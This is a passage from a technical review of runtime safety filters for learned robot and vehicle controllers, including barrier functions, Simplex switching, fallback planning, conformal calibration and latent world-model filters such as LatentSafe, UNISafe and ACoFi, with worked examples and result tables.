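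This only works if the unknown quantity is constant. If the drift can change by 0.05 m/s between measurements, the robot has to widen its range by that much on both sides each time, and the worst case can get worse again. A measurement of 0.6 m/s would not overlap with the widened range of 0.2 to 0.45 m/s. That would prove one of the assumptions wrong, and the robot would need a fallback that does not depend on them.

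Bounds learned with a Gaussian process can widen as well as tighten. The theorem therefore does not cover the update that shrank the safe set during the second quadrotor flight. Even so, the quadrotor's whole flight path lay within the final safe set, including the part it flew before the computer had calculated that set.

### Keeping the last good plan

When fog suddenly halves the car's sensing range, the car can still use what its sensors detected a moment earlier, when they covered 80 metres of road and found no stationary obstacle. If it brakes immediately, it stops in those 80 metres. This is safe if the old estimate was correct, nothing has moved onto the road since, and the brakes still work as expected. If rain reduces the braking from 4 to 2 m/s² at the same time, the car needs 148 metres, so the stored plan no longer stops it within the road it has checked.

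*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* builds a controller on this idea. In every cycle, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same command. The fallback plan uses only sensors that keep working when the perception network fails. It must end in a recovery set, a set of states in which the machine can stay safe without the network. For a drone, the recovery set could be every state in which it has landed away from a road.

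If an alarm goes off in the next cycle, the machine carries out the fallback plan it already has. If there is no alarm, the rest of that plan is still valid, and the controller can extend it by staying in the recovery set. A feasible plan therefore always exists, which proves recursive feasibility. The proof assumes that the first plan is feasible and that perception error stays within a chosen bound until an alarm.

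One simulation shows how this changes normal driving or flying. Two controllers, both with a perfect alarm, had to fly a drone across a road on which it must not land. The first kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. The second looked for a landing place only after its vision had failed, and it landed on the road.

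Real alarms miss some failures, so the researchers calibrate theirs on recorded runs in which perception failed. They take one anomaly score from each of these runs, at the moment when the error first exceeds the bound. This avoids the dependence between neighbouring frames. It also limits the rate of missed failures instead of the rate of false alarms. The probability that the machine stays within its limits for the whole run is at least

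1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV

Here δ is the miss rate the designer chooses and N is the number of recorded failures. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between calibration and deployment conditions. If TV is zero, a total risk of 10 per cent requires at least ten recorded failures, and a risk of one in a thousand requires a thousand. With fewer recorded failures, the alarm has to go off every time. TV can be as large as 1, which would leave no guarantee, and the researchers know of no tight limit on it without further assumptions.

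The alarm was tested on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway using a network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings. Rain, snow or darkness could make the network unreliable, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The miss rate stayed within its limit at every setting. With a total risk of 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80 per cent of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

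The test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so they do not show how the alarm would perform in new conditions. The recursive feasibility proof did not fully apply, because the estimated position could leave the recovery set while the real one was still inside it. The researchers therefore also triggered the fallback whenever the controller found no acceptable plan.

### Planning around people

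Pedestrians make it harder to keep an old plan because they move. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) covers a robot that plans to the end of a short mission and updates its plan at every step. A network predicts each pedestrian's position at every future step, and conformal prediction puts a region around each prediction.

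Suppose the robot plans to be 5.5 metres along a corridor at step 20. At the start, the network predicts that a pedestrian will be between 1 and 5 metres along at that step, so the plan is acceptable. Two steps later, the network revises the range to between 3 and 6 metres. A planner that uses only the latest prediction has to reject the plan, and it may have no time to find another.

Stamouli and colleagues avoid this by calibrating all the regions together. For each recorded trajectory, they divide every prediction error by its typical size and keep the largest result as the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region for every step contains the true position. In the example, the pedestrian must be in both regions, which leaves 3 to 5 metres, so the robot can keep its plan. Each new prediction can shrink the area the robot must avoid but never enlarge it.

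In a simulation with three pedestrians and 20 steps of an eighth of a second, with δ = 0.1, the regions contained the whole trajectory in 973 of 1,000 test cases. In the one case examined in detail, the new planner still had a solution at step 2, while an earlier planner that used only the latest regions had none because it now classed the destination as unsafe.

The drawback of recursive feasibility here is that a new prediction can never rule out an option that an earlier one allowed. If a pedestrian turns round and leaves the region first predicted for them, the robot may continue towards a place where the latest prediction puts them. Such cases fall within the 10 per cent failure probability, but a cautious designer would want a separate emergency stop for them. The proof also assumes that the robot does not influence how people walk. Stamouli and colleagues leave changes in pedestrian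 behaviour to future work.

### Whether any command is left

CBF filters do not plan ahead, so they need another way to check that a permitted command exists. If only the disturbance is uncertain, the wall robot can satisfy its filter by backing away faster. This may fail if the command's effect is uncertain too, because a stronger command also increases the margin the filter requires.

For example, suppose a command to back away at 1 m/s has an expected effect of 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. With β = 2, the filter's worst case is an effect of 0.4 m/s. If the standard deviation is 0.6 m/s, the margin grows by 1.2 m/s for every 1 m/s of expected effect, so a command to back away faster makes the worst case worse.

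Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, turn this into a general condition. With a single command, a solution always exists if

|w| > βσ_w

where w is the predicted effect of the command on the barrier function h and σ_w is its standard deviation. With several commands, one direction that passes this test is enough. A computer can check this before it solves for the command. If no direction passes, a solution may still exist when the machine is far enough from danger, and the paper gives exact conditions for that case.

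The theorem covers only the present moment, so it does not prove recursive feasibility. It also does not limit the size of the command, so a car may need more braking force than its tyres can provide.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car that approached a slower one. The car's true mass was 3,300 kilograms, twice the value in the model. A filter based on the wrong model let the car get too close after about seven seconds. They used data from that failed run to train a Gaussian process, then repeated the simulation, stopping a run whenever the new filter found no solution. They always stopped before the car became unsafe. After seven runs and 189 data points, the filter found a solution throughout the simulation.

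The lack of a solution was therefore a useful warning. The simulation could end at that point, but a real car would need a fallback. The method also began with data from an unsafe run.

The controller in this test has a safety condition and a stability condition that brings the car towards its desired speed. When the two conflict, the controller may relax the stability condition but never the safety condition.

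### When the error exceeds its bound

The methods so far offer nothing once an error exceeds its bound, although a small excess may do little harm. Input-to-state safety is a property that limits the damage. If the real error exceeds the filter's margin by at most ε, the CBF condition becomes

rate of change of h ≥ −γh − ε

When h falls to −ε/γ, the right side is zero, so h cannot fall further. The machine may leave the safe set, but by at most ε/γ.

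In the earlier example, the wall robot had a margin of 0.4 m/s and a real drift of 0.5 m/s. The excess is 0.1 m/s, so with γ = 1 the robot can cross the boundary by at most 0.1 metres. It can still hit the wall if the boundary is the wall itself, but not if the designer has put the boundary half a metre in front of the wall.

The same formula applies when the boundary moves and the filter does not account for its speed. If the boundary approaches at 0.3 m/s, the robot can end up as much as 0.3 metres on the wrong side. If the boundary jumps forward and leaves the robot 1 metre outside, the condition requires the robot to return, and after two seconds the robot is 0.14 metres outside. This works only if the motors are strong enough for the robot to back away at 1 m/s at first.

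A larger γ reduces the violation, but it also lets the robot approach the boundary faster and requires it to retreat faster. The method also needs a limit on ε, but a perception network can be wrong by any amount on an unfamiliar image, and ε/γ may then exceed the size of the room.

### Switching back and forth

Engineers have to design a Simplex system's switching rule for each use (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). At a minimum, the rule must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

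*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule that shrinks the set of recoverable states by the furthest the machine can move in one time step. The fallback takes over as soon as the machine leaves this smaller set.

If the same boundary triggers both the switch to the fallback controller and the switch back to the learned one, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, as they did in the first quadrotor flight. An uncertainty signal that fluctuates around a threshold has the same effect. The usual solution is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for switching in each direction. For example, a car could switch to its fallback when its estimated range falls below 40 metres and switch back only when the range rises above 50.

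Another cure is a minimum dwell time, a period during which the fallback keeps control. Rapid switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Suppose each controller reduces its own measure of error by a factor of e^(−λT) over a time T, and each switch can multiply the error by up to μ (mu). The error shrinks overall if

T > ln(μ)/λ

With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, each controller must stay in charge for at least 2.8 seconds. A learned controller usually has no such proof of stability, and a filter cannot leave it in charge for a fixed time when danger approaches. In practice, the dwell time therefore applies only to the fallback, giving it time to settle the machine before the learned controller takes over again.

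Jäger and colleagues used this approach for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran nearly 1.2 million short simulations of the fallback from different starting positions. From every recoverable start, the robot stayed within 0.681 metres of the path and settled in at most 12.45 seconds, which they chose as the dwell time.

They then simulated a square course with two learned controllers, one of them deliberately undertrained. The table gives the largest deviation over 30 runs and the average speed.

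| Controller | Deviation alone | Deviation with Simplex | Speed alone | Speed with Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1.375 m | 0.708 m | 0.730 m/s | 0.492 m/s |
| Undertrained | 2.753 m | 0.936 m | 0.805 m/s | 0.500 m/s |

The robot always stayed within the 1-metre limit, but both Simplex versions exceeded the 0.681 metres found in the analysis, so the limit held because of the spare distance between the two figures. Jäger and colleagues attribute the excess to sharp corners that their random test paths had not covered.

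Much of the lost speed comes from the long dwell time. At the fallback's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot travels about 6 metres before it can switch back, and the sides of the course are only 7.5 to 10 metres long. On a gently curving course, the fully trained controller lost almost no speed.

*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes a weighted mix of the two controllers' commands, because a sudden switch between them could disrupt sensitive devices such as pacemakers. However, a mix of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands steers the vehicle straight into it.

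### Giving control back

The original Simplex design kept a failed controller switched off until a person turned it on again. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for automatically returning control to the network, which they retrained while the fallback was in control.

The design was tested on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres, which includes 0.2 metres for braking, a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for gaps between the sensors. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres ensures that the fallback won't be needed for the next four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

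Another rule simulates the network's behaviour over the next few steps and returns control to the network only if the fallback would not have to intervene. Phan and colleagues point out that the choice of return rule does not affect safety, since the fallback can take over again at any time; a poor rule only causes more switching.

While the fallback drives, the network keeps outputting commands, and a simulator computes what they would have done. The network learns from these results, with a large penalty for commands that would have led to an unrecoverable state. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

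The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Retraining also changes the component, so engineers would have to recheck the uncertainty signal's calibration for it.

The same paper tests a simulated artificial pancreas, where the fallback can only switch off the insulin pump. It cannot remove insulin the patient has already received, so it has to take over well before blood sugar gets too low. Such a limited fallback leaves the learned controller a small envelope. Jäger and colleagues found the same with their simple path follower, and they suggest using several fallbacks for different situations.

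Automatic return is harder when perception has failed. Phan and colleagues assume that the switch has access to the machine's full state, so it can detect the next danger even if the network's output is still wrong. A machine that needs the network to locate itself lacks this independent check. The fallback-safe controller therefore never returns to normal operation after an alarm. Its calibration covers only the first failure in each run, and each return would add another chance of missing a failure. If each return carried a 1 per cent risk, the total risk over ten returns could be nearly 10 per cent. Engineers would also need calibration data from the conditions that follow a return.

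### An envelope that follows a fault

An envelope can also move in the wrong direction because the automation has distorted the data used to set it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) studies automation that adds its own commands to a pilot's. Some designs estimate the pilot's workload during the flight and adjust this assistance accordingly. If faulty assistance makes the pilot work harder, the system may treat the higher workload as normal and keep allowing the assistance that caused it.

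The remedy is to run a model of the same flight without assistance and use it to set the workload limits. Another barrier function keeps the real aircraft close to the modelled one. The filter always has a solution, because switching off the assistance satisfies every condition. In simulations of an F-16, this method prevented the limits from drifting in four cases of severely unsafe assistance.

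The proof assumes linear models of the aircraft and the pilot, and that the pilot can keep the aircraft stable without help. A driverless car has no pilot to take over, but its designers could still base its limits on a source that the learned component cannot influence.

### Assumptions and guarantees

In the table, "correct bound" means that the real error or disturbance stays within the stated limit.

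| Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rate condition | Brakes already working at a known strength, stationary obstacles, range shrinking no faster than v + aτ | The car can always stop within its sensing range |
| Tightening bounds, Fisac and colleagues | Correct new bound that lies within the old one along the edge of the set | The old safe set remains safe |
| Stored fallback, *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* | Workable plan at the start, correct perception bound until the alarm, reliable backup sensors, known recovery set | A plan exists at every step until the alarm, and the machine stays within its limits afterwards |
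| The same with a calibrated alarm | As above, but the alarm may miss failures | Safety for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − TV |
| Shrinking-horizon planning, Stamouli and colleagues | Workable plan at the start, pedestrians who behave as in the calibration data and do not react to the robot | A plan exists at every step, and the whole mission is safe with probability at least 1 − δ |
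| Gaussian process CBF, Castañeda and colleagues | Correct bound, no limit on command size, \|w\| > βσ_w in some direction | A permitted command exists now, but perhaps not later |
| Input-to-state safety | Excess error of at most ε, enough power to carry out the retreat | The barrier function never falls below −ε/γ if the machine starts inside the safe set |
| Dwell time | Stable controllers, known values of μ and λ, enough time between switches | Switching does not make the machine unstable |
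| Automatic return, Phan and colleagues | Known state, correct model of the next step, verified fallback | The machine stays safe under any return rule that respects the takeover condition |
| Limits from an unassisted model, Uzun and Yildiz | Linear models, stable flight without assistance | The filter always has a solution, and workload stays within its limits |

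## Robots that see through cameras: safety filters built on learned world models

The results in that table assume that engineers can describe the machine with a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. A robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them is much harder to describe. Its cameras cannot see the sweets inside the bag, and nobody has workable equations for how a soft bag, loose sweets and a gripper affect one another. But a spill is easy to recognise in a picture, and a robot can record thousands of pictures.

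*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents LatentSafe, a safety filter built from such recordings. LatentSafe replaces the physical model in reachability analysis with a learned world model. Several later filters adapt to the world model's errors.

### From images to a safety value

LatentSafe has four learned parts. Two of them, an encoder and a dynamics model, form the world model. The encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a latent state z. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state, ẑ′, from z and a proposed action.

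The third part is a failure classifier, ℓ(z), trained on images labelled as safe or failed. It outputs a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures, but it detects a spill only once the sweets are on the table.

The fourth part, the value function V(z), estimates whether the robot can still avoid a failure. It should satisfy

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(ẑ′) }

Suppose the gripper has just yanked the bag up by its closed end. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.8. But if even the best action leads to a predicted state with a value of −0.3, V(z) is also −0.3, so the robot can no longer prevent a spill.

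The quadrotor's computer solved a similar problem on a grid of two variables. Here the latent state has hundreds of variables or more, so a grid is impossible and the team approximated V with reinforcement learning. The algorithm starts from a recorded image, tries actions inside the world model instead of on the real robot, and adjusts V until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. In a car simulation, the team stopped each of these rollouts after 25 steps to keep the predictions close to the training data. To make the learning converge, they used a slightly different equation:

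V(z) = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(ẑ′) }

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, unrelated to the γ in a control barrier function.

The same training produces a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest predicted value. This is the fallback. During operation, the filter predicts the result ẑ′ of each proposed action and applies a simple switching rule:

- If V(ẑ′) > ε, the robot carries out the proposed action.
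- Otherwise, the robot carries out the safety policy's action.

The threshold ε could in theory be zero, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 on the real arm to allow for numerical errors and delays.

### Where LatentSafe worked and where it failed

The car simulation was simple enough for a grid calculation to show exactly which states were safe. The car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and LatentSafe received only the car's heading and a picture of the scene. It wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of all states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. In a test of 250 starting states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle, LatentSafe's safety policy avoided it from 240, and a version that knew the car's exact position did so from 246.

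In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one unsafe sequence, the classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36 to 20 per cent, and the arm still finished its task in all the runs where no block fell.

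For the bag of sweets, the team made 1,300 recordings with a real arm: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 with one. They then tested the filter on a deliberately bad controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in four of 15 with it, and three of those four lost only one sweet. The filter did not increase spills for a well-trained controller, which lost one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without it.

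The team had trained the filter with red Skittles bags, but it also prevented spills from green and purple ones, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, although with the Classic bag it started to intervene too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, while the dynamics model had never learned how they move.

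The M&M's test shows why such a filter needs an uncertainty signal. LatentSafe does not measure how reliable its predictions are, and it comes with no formal safety assurance because its world model, classifier and value function can all be wrong.

LatentSafe also needs a new value function for every new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one value function for many possible failures, and a user shows the robot a picture of what to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. It uses conformal prediction to decide how similar a scene must be to the picture to count as a failure. The user can therefore change what the filter avoids, but the filter does not become more cautious when the world model is unreliable.

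### UNISafe: avoiding unfamiliar predictions

A world model can predict safe outcomes for dangerous situations that are missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a world model trained on recordings in which a simulated car never enters a certain forbidden area. When the team used the model to predict a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place outside it. A value function trained on such predictions will classify the drive as safe.

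The paper's filter, UNISafe, therefore treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several small networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u, the Jensen-Rényi divergence described earlier, is the uncertainty signal. Conformal prediction on familiar recordings sets a threshold for it, written here as u_max. UNISafe then replaces the classifier's output with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u) }

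where κ (kappa) is a positive constant. If u is above the threshold, the result is negative even when the classifier detects nothing wrong. The team trained the value function and the safety policy with this combined measure. UNISafe can therefore do more than raise an alarm at an unfamiliar state, because it can steer away early from states that lead to one.

The fallback takes over during operation if the proposed action has too much disagreement or too low a value. If even the fallback's action has too much disagreement, the robot should stop and ask for help. In a test with a tower of Jenga blocks, a target block of a new colour did not trigger this stop, but more drastic changes to the picture did.

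UNISafe helps most when data are scarce. In one car simulation with training data from 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones, LatentSafe classed 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, while UNISafe misclassified 5 per cent. With 500 or more random drives, the two filters were equally accurate.

In the next test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives percentages over 1,000 starting positions, and its last column shows the average share of steps in which the filter intervened. The method in the final row uses a disagreement measure that does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

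| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Filtered steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| LatentSafe | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe, mixed uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

The mixed measure prevented slightly more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. This supports the usual advice to base the envelope on epistemic uncertainty. UNISafe itself also intervened often, in more than a third of all steps.

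With a different task controller, trained by imitation, LatentSafe raised the failure rate from 44 to 51 per cent. UNISafe cut it to 15 per cent, although 28 per cent of its runs remained unfinished.

Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm to replay 50 recorded movements that had knocked over the Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of the replays with UNISafe and 82 per cent with LatentSafe, even though they had raised LatentSafe's threshold to make it intervene earlier.

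### ACoFi: adjusting the threshold

UNISafe's disagreement threshold and value function stay fixed after training. ACoFi, the adaptive filter by Huriot and colleagues, instead adjusts the switching threshold in response to errors observed in the robot's value estimates.

Before each step, the filter computes Q(z, a), the estimated value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. Once the next image arrives and the encoder has turned it into a latent state z′, the filter can compute a better estimate:

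R = (1 − γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), V(z′) }

If Q was higher than R, the first estimate was too optimistic. The score is the size of this error, max(Q − R, 0), and an estimate that was too pessimistic scores zero. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) turns the past scores into an allowance q, which grows after misses. The filter permits the proposed action only if

Q(z, a) > q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ(z)

With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and ℓ(z) = 2, the threshold is 0.14 when q is zero, so an action with a Q of 0.5 passes. If recent errors raise q to 0.6, the threshold becomes 0.74 and the same action fails.

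In the long run, permitted task actions lead to states with a learned value below ε in at most a fraction α of steps, where α is the target miss rate. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies to the learned value, which may be wrong, and does not assume that the safety policy is safe.

ACoFi was compared with a fixed threshold in a simulation of a car that had to pass two obstacles. Some tests randomly changed the car's speed, steering or both at every step. The table shows the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, in which the learned value was too low.

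| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car always reached its goal. ACoFi used the safety policy more often, for example in 22 steps instead of 10 under training conditions.

In a more complex driving game, ACoFi reduced the number of low-value steps from 140 per 1,000 with a fixed threshold to between 20 and 54, depending on α. With either filter, the car reached only about one goal per run, compared with about six without a filter.

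These results are counts of low values rather than collisions. The same learned value function controls the filter and scores it, so a danger that the function misses would not appear in the results.

### Cao and Bansal: searching for a worse state nearby

John Cao and Somil Bansal, in *When World Models Lie*, base their uncertainty signal on something the robot observes more directly. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the new image:

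e = ‖z − ẑ‖

This is a residual, like those described earlier, but between latent states instead of physical measurements. The filter then works as follows:

1. It adds e to a list of past errors, and ACI turns the list into a radius.
2. It predicts the latent state ẑ′ that the proposed action will produce.
3. It searches all latent states within that radius of ẑ′ for the one with the lowest value.
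4. It permits the action only if this lowest value is above the threshold.

The search follows the slope of V downhill and returns to the edge of the permitted region whenever it steps outside. Suppose V is 0.5 at the predicted state, falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and must stay above 0.15. If the region has a radius of 0.5, the lowest value of V is 0.4 and the action passes. If the radius is 2, the lowest value is 0.1 and the safety policy takes over.

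The filter is most cautious at the start of a run, because it has few errors to learn from and so sets the radius to the cap described earlier.

### A comparison of the four filters

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi in two simulations and on a real arm. They trained the world models and the other three filters themselves, and gave all four filters the same switching threshold within each arm experiment. A shared threshold may not be fair to every method. In the Jenga replays, Seo and colleagues had used thresholds of 0.05 for UNISafe and 0.2 for LatentSafe because the two produce different ranges of values.

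In the first simulation, a car drives into a slippery area, where it travels at 1.5 times the speed in its training data. The world model had learned from 1,500 drives without such an area. After the car entered it, the disagreement among UNISafe's networks hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the collision, because the networks had all learned the normal speed and made the same wrong prediction. A map of the disagreement over many positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the slippery area and the rest.

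ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up. The second value estimate was at least as high as the first, so the filter registered no error. The score measured only whether the two estimates were consistent, and both came from a value function trained on the same incorrect world model.

The car crashed with each of the three earlier filters. With the new filter, the prediction error rose sharply as the car entered the slippery area, the radius grew, and the safety policy steered the car around the obstacle. This single case was designed to expose the weakness, so it shows that the earlier signals can miss such a change, but not how often they do.

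Berger and colleagues had already found that ensemble disagreement can stay low while prediction errors grow. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* examined a world model in the driving simulator CARLA. The model's predictions lost track of obstacles, so the car avoided none of them unless it was given their exact coordinates. Ensemble disagreement gave no useful warning, with an AUROC of 0.52 for detecting obstacles, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

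#### The simulated arm

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 recordings, 1,286 of which showed failures. Under familiar conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others.

Cao and Bansal then made the predictions less accurate by changing the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, or by giving it images two or four steps old. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because the safety policy could not bring the arm back to familiar conditions. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's many possible contacts and movements make disagreement more common than in the car simulation.

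The paper's filter had the highest success rate under these changes and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi. It does not avoid states merely because they are unfamiliar. Once the safety policy had pulled the arm back from the vase, the value rose again and the task controller could continue. But more of the filter's runs remained unfinished than under familiar conditions, partly because the task controller had never learned to resume after an interruption.

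Which filter is better here depends on how bad it is for the robot to stop. Cao and Bansal argue that breaking a vase does permanent damage, while an unfinished run leaves everything intact. By that argument, UNISafe's low failure rate is an advantage wherever a person can restart the robot.

#### The tomato and the dustpan

The real arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and a tomato outside the bin counted as a failure. The team replayed recorded movements under three conditions: ordinary throws, throws with a sudden jerk, and throws in which the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second. The team tested each of four filters on 20 recordings that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded per condition, for a total of 480 runs.

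A rescue is a failed recording in which the filter prevents the failure. The results were:

- **Ordinary throws:** all four filters rescued a significant number.
- **Sudden jerk:** the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures.
- **Delayed images:** the new filter still rescued a significant number, and the best of the other three managed only half as many.

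UNISafe probably did well with the jerk because its signal detects unfamiliar actions, and the jerk was unfamiliar. But old images of an ordinary throw still look familiar. In one run with such images, UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold and ACoFi's score stayed low, while the latent prediction error was high throughout and rose further as the dustpan tipped.

Replays cannot show whether the robot would stall or finish its task after an intervention. The delayed images also favor the new method because they directly create a mismatch between prediction and observation. An independent team would need to test all four filters with a live controller and failures that none of the developers chose.

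Searching for the lowest value slows the new filter, which needed 39.59 milliseconds per step on a high-end graphics card, compared with 18.09 for LatentSafe, 17.42 for UNISafe and 17.17 for ACoFi. This was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second and so has 67 milliseconds for each step. At 30 actions a second, the limit would be 33 milliseconds, and the filter would be too slow without further optimisation.

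Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee. In the slippery area, the car still had several steps left to turn after the first large error. With a bag of M&M's, the first large error might come when the sweets are already sliding out, so an early signal such as UNISafe's could complement Cao and Bansal's.

### Training against the worst plausible outcome

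A filter can also prepare for bad outcomes. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) consider a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. Existing latent filters judge an action by its ordinary predicted outcome, so they may class this movement as safe.

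LUCID trains the value function and the safety policy against an opponent that chooses the worst next latent state from a set of plausible ones. This restores the game between control and disturbance from classical reachability analysis.

It is difficult to decide which latent states are plausible. In physical space, an engineer can assume a maximum force for a gust of wind. In latent space, however, a physically impossible state can be close to a possible one, and an opponent that may choose impossible states will make almost every action look dangerous. Seo and Bajcsy give the example of a car whose steering randomly reverses. Driving straight past an obstacle is safe because there is no steering to reverse, but an implausible prediction could still show the car turning into the obstacle.

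LUCID therefore measures how much a possible outcome differs from the distribution that the world model predicts, rather than its plain distance in latent space. It also excludes states that an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector rejects, and it uses conformal prediction to determine how large the set of possible outcomes should be. On a real robot arm, LUCID's safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

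The warning about distance also applies to Cao and Bansal's search, since it covers every latent state within a certain radius. They cap the radius, which makes the search less likely to include impossible states but does not rule them out.

### Information that the encoder discards

None of these adjustments can restore information that is missing from the latent state. An encoder learns to keep what helps the world model predict, which may not include everything that matters for safety. If the encoder gives the same latent state to a safe scene and a dangerous one, the filter has to treat both alike. A cautious filter will then refuse safe actions as well as dangerous ones.

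Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how many safe actions a filter must reject to refuse every unsafe one in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sort recorded actions into cells, each containing similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 150 out of 1,000 safe actions lie in such cells, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse those 150 to refuse every unsafe action, so it rejects at least 15 per cent of the safe actions.

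The figure depends on how finely the engineers divide the cells, and a trained classifier can make different decisions within one cell. The overlap is therefore most useful for comparing encoders that use the same division. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs this way in a simulated navigation task. One added a safety classifier to a finished world model, another used the safety labels while training the world model, and the third trained a separate encoder for safety alone.

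The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. With the same limit on accepted unsafe actions, its filter also refused the fewest safe ones and let the robot reach the most goals. The separate encoder can recover details that the world model's encoder discards, but only if the robot's sensors capture them. For example, a better encoder can't recover the amount of oil on the spatula if the camera image doesn't show it.

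## Driving: distance from other road users, speed and permitted conditions

Engineers can model a car's own motion fairly well, but they have no equations for what the people around it will do. A driving system therefore needs a forecast of where each nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian is heading, and a learned component usually supplies it. When the forecast or the sensors become less reliable, the system can leave more room around others, slow down, or stop driving in those conditions.

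### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, start from the fact that no predictive model is perfect, because people can always move in a way that the model considers unlikely. Their approach keeps track of how well a person's recent movements fit the model, and widens the forecast when the fit is poor. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, use the same approach for robots among pedestrians. Their model gives each possible movement u a utility Q(u), which is higher if the movement suits the person's goal. The probability of a movement is

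P(u) = exp(βQ(u)) / Σ exp(βQ(u′))

where the sum runs over all possible movements. This β is unrelated to the number of standard deviations in a barrier function's margin. With a large β, the person almost always makes the best movement for their goal. With β near zero, all movements are about equally likely.

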